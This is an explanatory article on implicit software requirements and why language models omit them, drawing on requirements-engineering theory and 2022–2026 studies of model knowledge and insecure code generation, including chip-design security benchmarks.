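# Why language models miss implicit software requirements, and what their specifications leave out as a result

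## What an implicit requirement is and how a designer infers one

Requirements engineering is the branch of software development for finding out and writing down what a system must do. A *requirement* is something that must be true of the software, or of its effect on the world, to meet its users' needs. A *specification* describes what the software must do, in ordinary language or in a formal notation that a computer can check. *Domain knowledge* is the facts, rules and customs of the field in which people will use the software, such as medicine or banking. For decades, human programmers read the requirements and could supply some of that knowledge themselves. Language models now do much of the programming. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) expect this to shift engineering effort from writing correct code towards stating and checking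 requirements.

An *implicit requirement* is one that a request doesn't state but that its author needs, or that the system needs to be safe and lawful. In *domain inference*, a designer derives such requirements from the request and knowledge of the domain.

### A clinic's request

Suppose a clinic asks for a system in which "staff can look up patient records and patients can book appointments". A programmer could build exactly that and still let anyone who found the web address read every patient's history. An experienced designer would add at least the following requirements.

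| What the designer adds | The domain knowledge behind it |
|---|---|
| Everyone logs in | Health records are confidential, and a web page is open to strangers until somebody closes it |
| Patients see only their own record | A patient has a claim to their own history and none to a neighbour's |
| Staff see only patients they treat | Confidentiality also applies between colleagues, and employees do get curious about relatives and celebrities |
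| An emergency override | An unconscious patient may arrive in front of a doctor who has never treated them, and waiting for permission could kill |
| An audit log of who opened which record, and when | A prying employee has a valid account, so a lock does not stop them, but a trace can expose them |
| Removal of departed staff | People leave their jobs, and their accounts stay open until somebody closes them |
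| No double booking | A doctor sees one patient at a time, and two patients may press the button in the same second |

The additions depend on each other. An override makes sense only because there is a limit, and the log makes the override acceptable, since without a record any employee could declare an emergency.

Most of the list concerns *access control*, which means setting and enforcing rules about who may see or change what. *Authentication* establishes who is asking, usually with a password or a code sent to a phone. *Authorization* then determines whether that person may do what they are asking to do. The simplest way to decide this is by *role*. The system labels each account "patient", "receptionist" or "doctor" and attaches permissions to the label. But every patient has the same label, so if the program checks only that the person asking is a patient, a patient can read someone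 else's history by changing the number at the end of a web address from 1041 to 1042. Preventing this takes an *ownership check*, which tests whether a record belongs to or is assigned to the person asking for it. The check has to run on every request, whether it is part of a database query or of access rules written as separate code. For doctors, it also needs data on who treats whom, which the clinic never mentioned storing.

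### When a specification is enough

The standard account of what the designer is doing comes from two researchers who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, locate every requirement in the world outside the computer, which they call the environment. A specification covers only what the machine does at its border with that world. To get from the requirement to the specification, a designer needs facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a 1997 article by the same pair, puts the difference in grammatical terms: domain knowledge is in the indicative mood (what is so), while requirements and specifications are in the optative (what we would like to be so). In the notation that Santos, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements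 Satisfiability with In-Context Learning*, take over from Zave and Jackson, the specification S and the domain knowledge K must together entail the requirement R:

S, K ⊢ R

Jackson and Zave give the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The program controlling the turnstile cannot detect an entry. It receives a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Three facts about the turnstile let the program enforce the requirement anyway. A visitor must push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first is through. A locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The specification can therefore be "once the number of pushes equals the number of coins,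 lock within 760 milliseconds". The requirement follows from this specification and the three facts.

If the turnstile is replaced by one with weaker damping, pushes can come 500 milliseconds apart. The same program can then let a second visitor in free, even though it still runs exactly as specified, because a premise in K has become false.

Domain knowledge also keeps a designer from requiring too much. Jackson and Zave's customer does not want to require that coins and entries alternate, one coin and then one person, because that would inconvenience teachers who bring a class. A designer who assumed they should alternate would add an *unneeded requirement*, the opposite error to missing one.

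The clinic's counterpart to the turnstile example is a nurse who resigns. Let R be "only people who work at the clinic can open a patient's record", and let S be "the system opens records only to users logged in with a staff account". For S to yield R, K must also state that everyone with a staff account works at the clinic. This is true on opening day but becomes false the first time a nurse resigns and the account stays open. The program then still meets S, but R fails. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, a specification may mention only what is visible to the machine, constrain only what the machine controls, and set conditions only on the present and the past. A resignation is not visible to the machine, so S cannot mention it. The designer therefore has to add a behaviour to S (an administrator can close an account, which ends access at once) and a fact to K (somebody tells the administrator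 on the day a staff member leaves). If nobody at the clinic has that job, the software cannot guarantee R.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, accordingly requires a specification to give the implementer enough to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. The clinic's sentence falls far short of this, so whoever builds from it has to supply that knowledge, K.

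### A test for incompleteness

The same logic gives a definition of what it means for a text to leave something out. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, study code that describes computer chips, where a flaw cannot be patched once the chip exists. They take a known kind of weakness and the set O of obligations that any design free of it must meet. A text s is incomplete with respect to that weakness if at least one obligation does not follow from what s states:

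Incomplete(s) ⟺ there is an o in O such that content(s) ⊬ o

A specification covers a requirement if the text entails that requirement, whatever words the text uses. In their example, a module that handles secrets must overwrite them when it finishes. The statement "the buffer reads as zero after completion" entails that obligation without mentioning security. Conversely, a clinic could write "the system must be secure", but those words alone would not establish whose record a patient may open.

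Incompleteness in this sense is always measured against a list of obligations. Yang and colleagues derive theirs from an industry catalogue, and they note that it does not give an exhaustive set. One unmet obligation is enough to prove a text incomplete, but a text that meets every obligation on the list may still miss others.

This definition and Zave and Jackson's formula imply that domain inference can supply an obligation o when content(s) does not entail o but content(s) and the domain knowledge K together do. If they do not, even an expert cannot infer o from the request.

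In ordinary language, deciding whether an entailment holds takes judgement. Santos and colleagues asked three investigators to decide whether 18 scenarios, taken from official guidance on European data protection law, met each of eight requirements for valid consent. All three used the same written rubric. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 before discussing their disagreements and 1 afterwards. The researchers then put the rubric into the prompt of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and had it judge descriptions of mobile apps. It was right in 96.7% of cases where a requirement was met and 93.2% of cases where it was not. So even this older model could check an entailment, provided somebody had written K down for it.

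### Why people leave things out

The clinic's author was following a normal convention of conversation, not being careless. Philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" describes a maxim of quantity, by which cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Listeners rely on this to infer the rest. Taken literally, "staff can look up patient records" is true of a system in which everybody can. A human listener understands it to mean only staff, because otherwise there would have been no reason to mention them. The zoo's customer stated both that people who pay get in and that people who don't pay stay out. The clinic stated only what should be possible, so the designer had to infer what the system should prevent, which accounts for nearly everything on the designer's list.

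Product research gives another reason why people leave requirements unstated. In a 1984 paper on quality, Noriaki Kano and colleagues separated features that delight customers from "must-be" features, which customers give no credit for but are angry to find missing. For example, patients do not praise a booking site for keeping their history private. When asked what they want, people tend to list what would please them and leave out must-be features.

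*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but do not write down. Breaux and Singhal write that people who commission software leave it out because they do not realise they have it or struggle to put it into words. A receptionist may keep the first slot after lunch free for patients whose morning appointments ran over, and never think of this as a rule. Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a survey of 75 papers, describe domain knowledge in general as often tacit, contained in individual expertise and in the way an organisation works. Reviewing earlier work, Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, report that some requirements are so obvious to an expert that they do not seem worth mentioning.

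Some omissions are deliberate because the information is in another document. OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, requires its engineers to list security countermeasures in a separate machine-readable file. Yang and colleagues counted 283 of them across 28 components, and none appeared only in the functional description. An engineer on the project knows to open the separate file, but a language model that receives just the functional description has no sign that the file exists.

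### Which omissions count as misses

Not everything a customer fails to mention is something a designer should have guessed. Four cases need separating.

Some unstated requirements follow from the meaning of the text alone. If patients can book appointments, the system must store appointments and track which times are free.

Other implicit requirements come from law or safety. In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, requires a unique identifier for each user, a procedure for accessing records in an emergency, and controls that record activity. An American clinic therefore needs the login, the override and the audit log even if its request doesn't mention them.

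A third group of requirements is customary in the field, and a contrary instruction overrides them. "No double booking" is a custom rather than a logical necessity, since a clinic may overbook on purpose because some patients never turn up. "Staff see only the records of patients they treat" suits a large hospital, but it may get in the way in a practice of three doctors who cover for each other, and they may prefer open access with a log. A good designer adds the customary rule and tells the customer, who can then object.

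Finally, there are private preferences, such as a manager's wish for a green calendar that starts on Sunday. A designer can't infer these from domain knowledge. In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models interview a simulated customer about 101 websites, each with details that the opening request left out. The models uncovered a fair number of the details about interaction and content, but almost none about visual style. Missing the style details should count as a weakness in interviewing, not inference, because the models could only have learned them by asking.

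A designer misses a requirement by omitting something that the text entails, the law demands or the field takes for granted, but not by failing to guess a preference. The line between custom and preference is blurred, which affects every count of what models miss. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *TESTJACK* while auditing tests of programming ability. One task asked for output to go to a file whose name follows a colon, as in "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The instructions did not say whether the program should handle a file name that itself contains a colon. The reference solution did, but many of the models' solutions did not. Yao and colleagues classed such cases as defects of the prompt and did not count them against the solutions. A stricter grader would have reported more misses from the same programs.

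### How well human analysts do it

The experienced designer in the clinic example is somewhat idealised. Hadar and colleagues followed two classes of final-year information systems students, who interviewed each other in the roles of analyst and customer and then interviewed real customers. The researchers collected 239 remarks about the effects of knowing the customer's field. Of these, 222 described benefits, and 107 of those were about how knowledge helps an interviewer ask focused questions. For example, an analyst who knows libraries might ask what happens when a reader returns a book late, whereas one who doesn't might ask how many users the system will have.

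The other 17 remarks described harms, and they came mostly from the students who had the knowledge. Some had skipped questions because the answers seemed trivial. One admitted on reflection, "I have basically decided the answer for the customer". A University of Waterloo thesis, *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, describes how an engineer who knows a field well can absorb its tacit assumptions and then overlook the same things that its experts find too obvious to mention.

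Domain knowledge and experience have smaller measured effects on how well analysts elicit requirements than the profession tends to assume. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo gave postgraduate students 30 minutes to interview a customer in a field they knew and another 30 in a field they did not, then repeated the exercise with two more fields. Neither round alone showed a significant difference. The pooled results showed a small advantage for the familiar field, but who was being interviewed mattered a good deal more. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues ran 12 quasi-experiments with 124 participants and found that no kind of experience had an effect in unfamiliar fields. In familiar fields, interviewing experience helped, while general professional experience had a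 moderate negative effect.

The same article reviews an older experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru that may be more useful for thinking about remedies. Experienced analysts who interviewed without a set structure extracted about 9% more business rules than novices who did the same, but the difference could have been due to chance. Novices who used a structured interview did better than both groups.

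These studies tested a related skill. The Madrid experiments measured how much an analyst learns from talking to a customer, not how many safeguards the analyst would add to a one-line request, and the study of domain knowledge excluded *non-functional requirements* (how well or how safely a system works). None of this work scored analysts on whether they included logins or audit logs. The experiments still make it doubtful that a typical human would produce the full clinic list, so a model that misses two of the seven items may be doing no worse than the person it replaces.

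### How a language model comes by its knowledge

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, developers run it over a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and after each batch they adjust the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model picks up domain knowledge in the process, because some knowledge of hospitals makes text about hospitals easier to predict. What it learns depends on what people wrote down. Breaux and Singhal point out that a model answers a question more accurately when its training text contains more relevant documents, and tacit knowledge is scarce in that text almost by definition.

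A pretrained model continues text, and it does not reliably answer requests until developers train it further, in a stage called *post-training*. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from human raters, from another model trained to imitate them or, for programming, from running the code against tests. Many recent models also learn during post-training to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

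The model's parameters normally stay fixed while someone uses it. It also works from the *prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the company that offers the product, the user's request, any attached documents and sometimes a few worked examples. Santos and colleagues put the consent guidance in the prompt. A *coding agent* is a language model that works in a loop over many steps, reading files, running programs and editing code. The result of each step joins the text it works from.

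So the fact that nurses resign can get into the clinic's program from the model's parameters, from the prompt, or from a file that an agent happens to read. A fact in the parameters may still not affect the output, because the request has to make the relevant words probable, and this request doesn't mention privacy, employment or law. Models also usually pick each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can produce a system with an ownership check on one run and without one on the next.

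## Domain knowledge the model never received

If neither the model's parameters nor its prompt contain the fact that nurses resign, the model cannot infer that somebody must close their accounts. It might still include account closure by imitating other staff systems. A fact can be missing from the parameters because it rarely appears in the training text, and from the prompt because nobody attached the document that contains it.

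### Why obvious facts are rare in text

Researchers trying to extract general knowledge from text met the first problem before large language models existed. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million, so a program that used frequency in text as a guide to the world would rank murder as more common than breathing. The phrase "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and people mentioned their eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens.

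One explanation for why people write about murder more often than breathing starts from Grice's maxim of quantity. Writers leave out general knowledge that their readers already share and report the exceptions. They also choose topics that interest people.

Unstated knowledge still leaves traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Software requirements probably leave similar traces. A news story about a hospital that fired an employee for reading a celebrity's medical record presupposes that employees may not read whatever records they like. Reporting bias may even increase the amount of text about rules that people break in interesting ways.

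Small language models reproduced the bias. Writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual, so "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of books. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely colour of most bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. Picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time, and RoBERTa did no better. The largest version of GPT-3, given five worked examples, reached 82.3%. A large enough model could evidently learn an object's usual colour from text that mostly mentions the exceptions.

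Larger models have not always made up for gaps in their training data. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models trained on pictures with captions. People rarely write captions that state where things are, how many there are or what is absent. The researchers estimated that, in one collection of two billion captions, 0.1% expressed a visible spatial relation and another 0.1% a genuine negation. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not produce the missing skills. Changing the instructions to caption writers did help. For the same photographs, some instructions produced two to three times as many examples of counting and spatial reasoning as others.

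Text-only models may behave differently, but requirements can also leave out negative statements. The clinic didn't list what its staff must not do, much as a caption writer doesn't list what is absent from a picture.

### Rare facts in old and new models

The main evidence that rarity causes errors comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

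Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do badly on rare facts because they saw few relevant documents or because the questions are harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions about rare facts, so seeing more relevant documents probably improves accuracy. From how accuracy rose with model size, the researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. They also expected little benefit from collecting more text, because facts that were rare in one collection were mostly rare in the others.

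Newer models have improved much more than that forecast implied. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring whether they had stored each fact separately from whether they could retrieve it. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to where the fact appears. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited.

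Retrieval depended more on how popular a fact was. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it correctly, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. Without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro met this standard for 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering added about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. So in these models, rarity now mostly affects whether the model can recall a stored fact when asked.

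Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers are likely to give it priority in training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from web pages that a standard quality filter discards. It contains 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The three strongest of 32 models failed outright on 2–3% of the questions, while a model with two billion parameters failed on 81%. But the top three gave both recorded answers only about half the time. Models included the less common answer more often when more documents supported it.

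Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources backed both answers, so these facts were not wholly obscure. Their result still suggests a risk for requirements. A model that has learned how most clinics schedule appointments could still fail to mention that a minority overbook on purpose. Such a failure would barely change average scores. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), argues more generally that common evaluations obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

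### Whether rarity explains the missing safeguards

Because tacit knowledge is scarce in training text, Breaux and Singhal expect models to do poorly on tasks that depend on it, and perhaps to make up what is missing. They inferred this and did not measure how well models handle tacit needs. The link between how rare knowledge is in training text and how accurate models are also looks weaker in the 2026 models than it did in BLOOM.

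The argument does hold for the receptionist who keeps the first slot after lunch free. If nobody has written that habit down, a model can't learn it from text.

But a requirement missing from one request may be written about at length elsewhere, as most of the clinic's are. The HIPAA Security Rule, which requires the login, the override and the audit log, is a published regulation. Yang and colleagues drew their hardware obligations from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that is also public. All five weakness families they chose are on the 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses, yet designs from the five current models in their benchmark passed the security tests in little more than a third of cases at best. Rarity cannot explain why models miss rules this well documented.

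A narrower version of the argument may hold. Kandpal and colleagues counted a document only if it contained both the subject of the question and the answer. When the two seldom appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Plenty of text about audit logs might therefore do little to help a model with the clinic's software if few documents connect audit logs with a plain request to "look up patient records". Compliance guides make that connection, but they start from the law rather than from the kind of request a designer starts with.

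A model's recall of a fact depends somewhat on the direction in which the source text stated it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it ran in reverse. When given a list of possible answers, models recognised the right one about as well or better in reverse. These experiments tested facts about people, places and dates, so applying the findings to software requirements is a conjecture. If they do apply, a model might readily agree that a clinic needs an audit log but still not propose one.

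### What the prompt leaves out

Some knowledge can reach a model only through the prompt. A model cannot learn from general text which doctors at a particular clinic cover for each other. Training also ends at some date, so a rule that changed last month has to come from a document or a search. Somebody must keep that document current, and Araújo and colleagues found that maintaining domain knowledge over the long term was a recurring difficulty in the studies they surveyed.

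OpenTitan, the open-source chip project that keeps its security countermeasures in a separate file, lists 31 of them for the component that encrypts data. One makes the registers that hold the key unreadable to software. Another overwrites those registers with pseudo-random data so that the key does not remain in them. OpenTitan's *Comportability Definition and Specification* sets out standard labels for countermeasures, each naming the thing to protect and the kind of protection.

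Yang and colleagues counted 283 security countermeasures in 28 of the 31 component designs that have a file for listing them. The other three files list none. None of the 283 appears only in the functional description, and from this count they infer that most security obligations never reach a model that receives just that description. The other three chip projects they drew on keep no such files, so even a human engineer working on those projects would have to find the obligations in a threat model or a review checklist.

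The survey supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Engineers must put every countermeasure in the file, so we would expect a count of zero "only in the description" even if the descriptions repeated all 283. The descriptions do repeat some. The feature list in OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification*, the functional description of the encryption component, includes masking against attackers who measure the chip from outside, protection against deliberately induced faults, and a way to load the key without exposing it to the processor. The list does not mention that software cannot read the key registers or that the component wipes them. A model working from this list would receive some of what it needs. To find out how much is missing across the project, someone would have to count the entries in the file that the descriptions omit.

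The gap also depends on how people use the model. A coding agent with access to the project's files could open the countermeasure list itself if something prompted it to look.

### What happened when researchers supplied documents

If missing knowledge were the only problem, adding the right documents to the prompt should fix it. This works fairly well for factual questions. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a search system retrieved a relevant document, the model depended much less on having seen many relevant documents in training.

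In *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering*, Resendez, Hornback and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for the requirements of a secure, privacy-preserving network for sharing health and genetic data across Europe. In each run, the model received either no background material, a summary of the project proposal, or literature from the field. The prompt also assigned it the role of paediatrician or geneticist, or no role. The researchers ran each of the 27 combinations of model, material and role 50 times, which produced 1,350 lists of requirements.

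They compared the lists with 366 requirements that experts had assembled over 18 months, drawing on the literature and on surveys, workshops and focus groups with about 60 participants. A program converted each requirement into numbers representing its meaning and counted a generated requirement as a match if its similarity to any of the experts' was at least 0.70 (identical texts score 1).

| Model | Average list length without documents | Share of the list matching a human requirement, across conditions | Condition with the highest share |
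|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 0.58–2.32% | Literature, no role |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 0.83–2.74% | Literature, paediatrician |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 1.37–5.33% | No documents, geneticist |

Few requirements matched under any condition. Gemini's best matching share amounts to roughly one requirement in a list of about 22. GPT and Claude scored highest with literature in the prompt, but by margins far smaller than the variation between runs. Assigning a role made little difference. The documents had their clearest effect on length, as the models wrote more than three times as many requirements without any documents as they did with the literature. Since the matching share barely changed, the longer lists probably contained more matches in total, but also far more material for a human to sift through.

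These percentages give the share of each model's list that resembled something on the human list. They do not show how many of the experts' 366 requirements each model found. The similarity score may also reject a requirement that states the same need at a different level of detail, and no second team of experts was scored to show what a good result would look like. Resendez and colleagues caution that the metric overlooks much of what distinguishes expert requirements, and that presenting the documents differently might have worked better. They also reached the models through an intermediary platform that may have added its own instructions.

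The human list came partly from negotiation between participants, and some of what they agreed on may not appear in any publication. A model that missed those requirements might still have read the literature correctly. The study therefore cannot separate knowledge that the documents lacked from knowledge that the models were given but did not turn into requirements.

The healthcare study does show that supplying background reading is a weak remedy by itself. GPT-4 did well in Santos and colleagues' consent experiment, but the prompt contained a rubric, so the model only had to compare a description with stated conditions. The models in the healthcare study had to identify which facts in the literature mattered to the system and determine what the system should do about them.

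## Knowledge the model has but does not apply

A current model will say, if asked, that one patient may not read another's medical history, and will explain why. But when asked to build a clinic's booking site, it may write a page that shows any patient's history to anyone who changes the number in the web address. Adding the confidentiality rule to its training data would do little to prevent this, because the model can already state the rule.

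### Models that recognise the flaws they write

In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models know the rules of secure programming and whether they apply them. They turned 456 published rules into 6,382 fixed-answer questions about what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it matters. Four models averaged between 86% and 97%, depending on the catalogue the rules came from. The models then wrote programs, which the researchers ran against functional tests and real attacks. On CWEval, a set of small programming tasks, the share of programs that worked and resisted attack was on average 47.9 percentage points below the knowledge score. On BaxBench, which asks for whole web applications, it was 72.9 points below.

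Those gaps overstate the problem, since a program that doesn't run counts against the model regardless of its security knowledge. Most of the BaxBench programs failed for that reason in most settings. A fairer measure counts only the programs that worked. With a plain prompt, 29% of the working CWEval programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were open to attack, as were 35% of its working BaxBench applications. In one task, a version of the open model Qwen2.5 that researchers had trained for security put a user's text straight into a web page, even though it could explain the rule against this. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a script in other people's browsers.

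Models sometimes introduce a security flaw and warn the developer about it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools, most of them from 2024, on 81 Python tasks. At least 73% of each tool's programs contained a vulnerability. Some came with a comment from the model such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Others turned on a debugging mode that can let strangers run code on the server, with a note telling the developer to turn it off later.

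Morkonda and colleagues say that models can find vulnerabilities in their own code. They don't say how often, but their results include a partial count. They used GPT-4o to scan every program for six of the twelve weaknesses they studied, and it reported 60 instances in its own code. The scanning prompt listed the six weaknesses, which made them much easier to notice.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested this more directly in *Broken by Default*. They run a security firm and used its own tool to prove that 89 model-written programs contained an exploitable flaw. They then asked the model that had written each program to review it for security, and the models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. The set contained no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large did flag all 17 of its own.

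### How a request about function leaves the rule unused

Each word a model writes depends on the text so far. For the clinic, that text starts with "staff can look up patient records". The program is likely to begin with a page that receives a patient's number. A database query comes next, because the request is about looking something up, and the obvious continuation is to display the result. An ownership check belongs between those two steps, but neither the request nor the code so far mentions confidentiality. Once the record is on the screen, the function looks finished, and the model moves on to booking.

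Let r stand for "the text so far has raised confidentiality". The chance that the program contains the check is then

P(check) = P(r) × P(check | r) + P(not r) × P(check | not r)

A question about confidentiality sets P(r) to 1, but a request for a booking site can leave it close to 0. A model may therefore do well on every question about the rule and still omit the check. The formula also separates failures where the subject never comes up from those where it does but the model still writes the wrong code.

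Everyday puzzles show more simply how what a request mentions competes with what it leaves out. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models gave the unstated fact some weight, since at any given distance they leaned less towards walking than in a control question about a coffee shop, but the short distance outweighed it. *BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40% on puzzles of this kind, also attributes the errors to knowledge that the model has but does not activate.

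Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the missing fact in the internal activity of two open models. They wrote 100 scenarios like the car wash, each paired with a version in which the hidden constraint no longer applied. A simple classifier given only this activity could tell which version the model had just read with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of that signal correlated only weakly with the model's answer (0.13 and 0.22).

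They then copied the internal state produced by a prompt that stated the constraint into a run where the prompt left the constraint implicit. This raised the odds of the right answer almost 600-fold in Qwen3-14B but had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

I would read "know" in the paper's title cautiously. The twins differ in wording, so the classifier may have partly detected the edit, and the copied state came from a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly. Still, the experiment shows that a model can represent a relevant difference between two requests without basing its answer on it.

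### Chip designs with the security duties left out

The best controlled test on code is SecRTL-Gen, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from 98 real chip designs. Each design appears in four languages (Verilog, SystemVerilog, VHDL and a Python library for hardware), for a total of 392 tasks. The model receives a description of what the module should do, with the security requirements removed, much as OpenTitan keeps its countermeasures in a separate file.

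An encryption module that must wipe its secrets when it finishes must also wipe them after an error or an abort, and keep leftover values off its outputs until the next use. A module that does none of this can still encrypt correctly, so Yang and colleagues wrote two sets of tests for each task. The functional tests compare outputs with the expected ones. The security tests check that the design prevents unsafe actions, such as reading a buffer after the operation has ended or reaching a register without the required privilege. Three engineers reviewed every case.

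Five models from 2026 attempted each task five times under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the functional description. Under the second, the model had to write a security analysis of the description before writing the code, but was given no security facts. Under the third, it was given the name and official description of the relevant weakness, for example "Sensitive Information in Resource Not Removed Before Reuse", and had to work out the requirements that followed.

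The table gives the percentage of designs that passed the functional tests, the security tests and both, in that order.

| Model | Plain prompt | Security analysis first | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 73.4 / 14.5 / 8.4 | 61.1 / 57.0 / 45.0 | 58.0 / 61.4 / 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.2 / 17.6 / 14.2 | 61.9 / 48.0 / 40.3 | 56.2 / 55.8 / 46.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.2 / 35.4 / 31.5 | 67.1 / 54.2 / 46.9 | 60.7 / 59.6 / 52.2 |
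| Mimo-v2.5-Pro | 74.2 / 28.7 / 24.8 | 64.9 / 57.8 / 51.2 | 62.1 / 63.5 / 54.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.4 / 20.1 / 16.1 | 61.9 / 54.1 / 44.7 | 63.7 / 56.8 / 48.1 |
| Mean | 76.3 / 23.3 / 19.0 | 63.4 / 54.2 / 45.6 | 60.1 / 59.4 / 50.2 |

With the plain prompt, only about a quarter of the working designs were also secure. Skill at the stated task didn't help much. Among the four models other than DeepSeek, MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional score but the second-lowest score for passing both sets of tests.

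### What the models were missing

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models could already write defensive hardware, but that the specification did not make them aware of the weakness. The results support the first claim well. The second is ambiguous, because being aware could mean knowing which weakness applies or just thinking about security. Naming the weakness raised the mean security score by 36.1 points over the plain prompt. Instructing the models to write a security analysis produced 30.9 of those points without telling them anything about chips, so they already had most of the relevant knowledge.

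However, the word "security" in the instruction was a hint. The instruction also made the models write at length before coding, and the study didn't test a general analysis that left out security, so we can't tell how much each contributed. This matters for the clinic case, where the author didn't mention security. An experienced designer would infer the need for confidentiality from "patient records" without being prompted, but with the second prompt, the model didn't have to make that inference.

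Naming the weakness added another 5 points on average, but about 40% of designs still failed the security tests. Some didn't compile, which counts as failing both sets of tests. In others, the model had to work out which registers the warning applied to. RTL-Obliger, the researchers' own tool, named the signals to protect, but most of the remaining failures occurred after the model had received those instructions.

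Studies of ordinary software disagree about how much a general reminder to write secure code helps. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), six commercial models produced safe code 84.3% of the time when the prompt asked for secure code, and 95.4% when it also identified the weakness relevant to the task. Identifying the weakness helped every model in every language tested. Blain and Noiseux, by contrast, found that a security instruction lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, across five somewhat older models and 50 tasks.

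Much of that difference probably comes from the kind of flaw. Many of Blain and Noiseux's tasks involve reserving memory in C. The program multiplies the number of items by the size of each. If the product is too large for the integer type, it wraps round to a small number and the program reserves too little space. The security instruction told the models to guard against integer overflow, but the rate of memory flaws hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suspect that most C code on the internet lacks this guard. In the formula's terms, P(check | r) was low even though the prompt had raised the subject.

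### Why the functional scores fell

Both security prompts lowered the SecRTL-Gen models' functional pass rate, from 76.3% to 63.4% with one and 60.1% with the other. More designs passed both the functional and security tests, but a chip team would not welcome the drop in functional correctness. Yang and colleagues don't classify the functional failures under these prompts, so explaining the drop requires other evidence.

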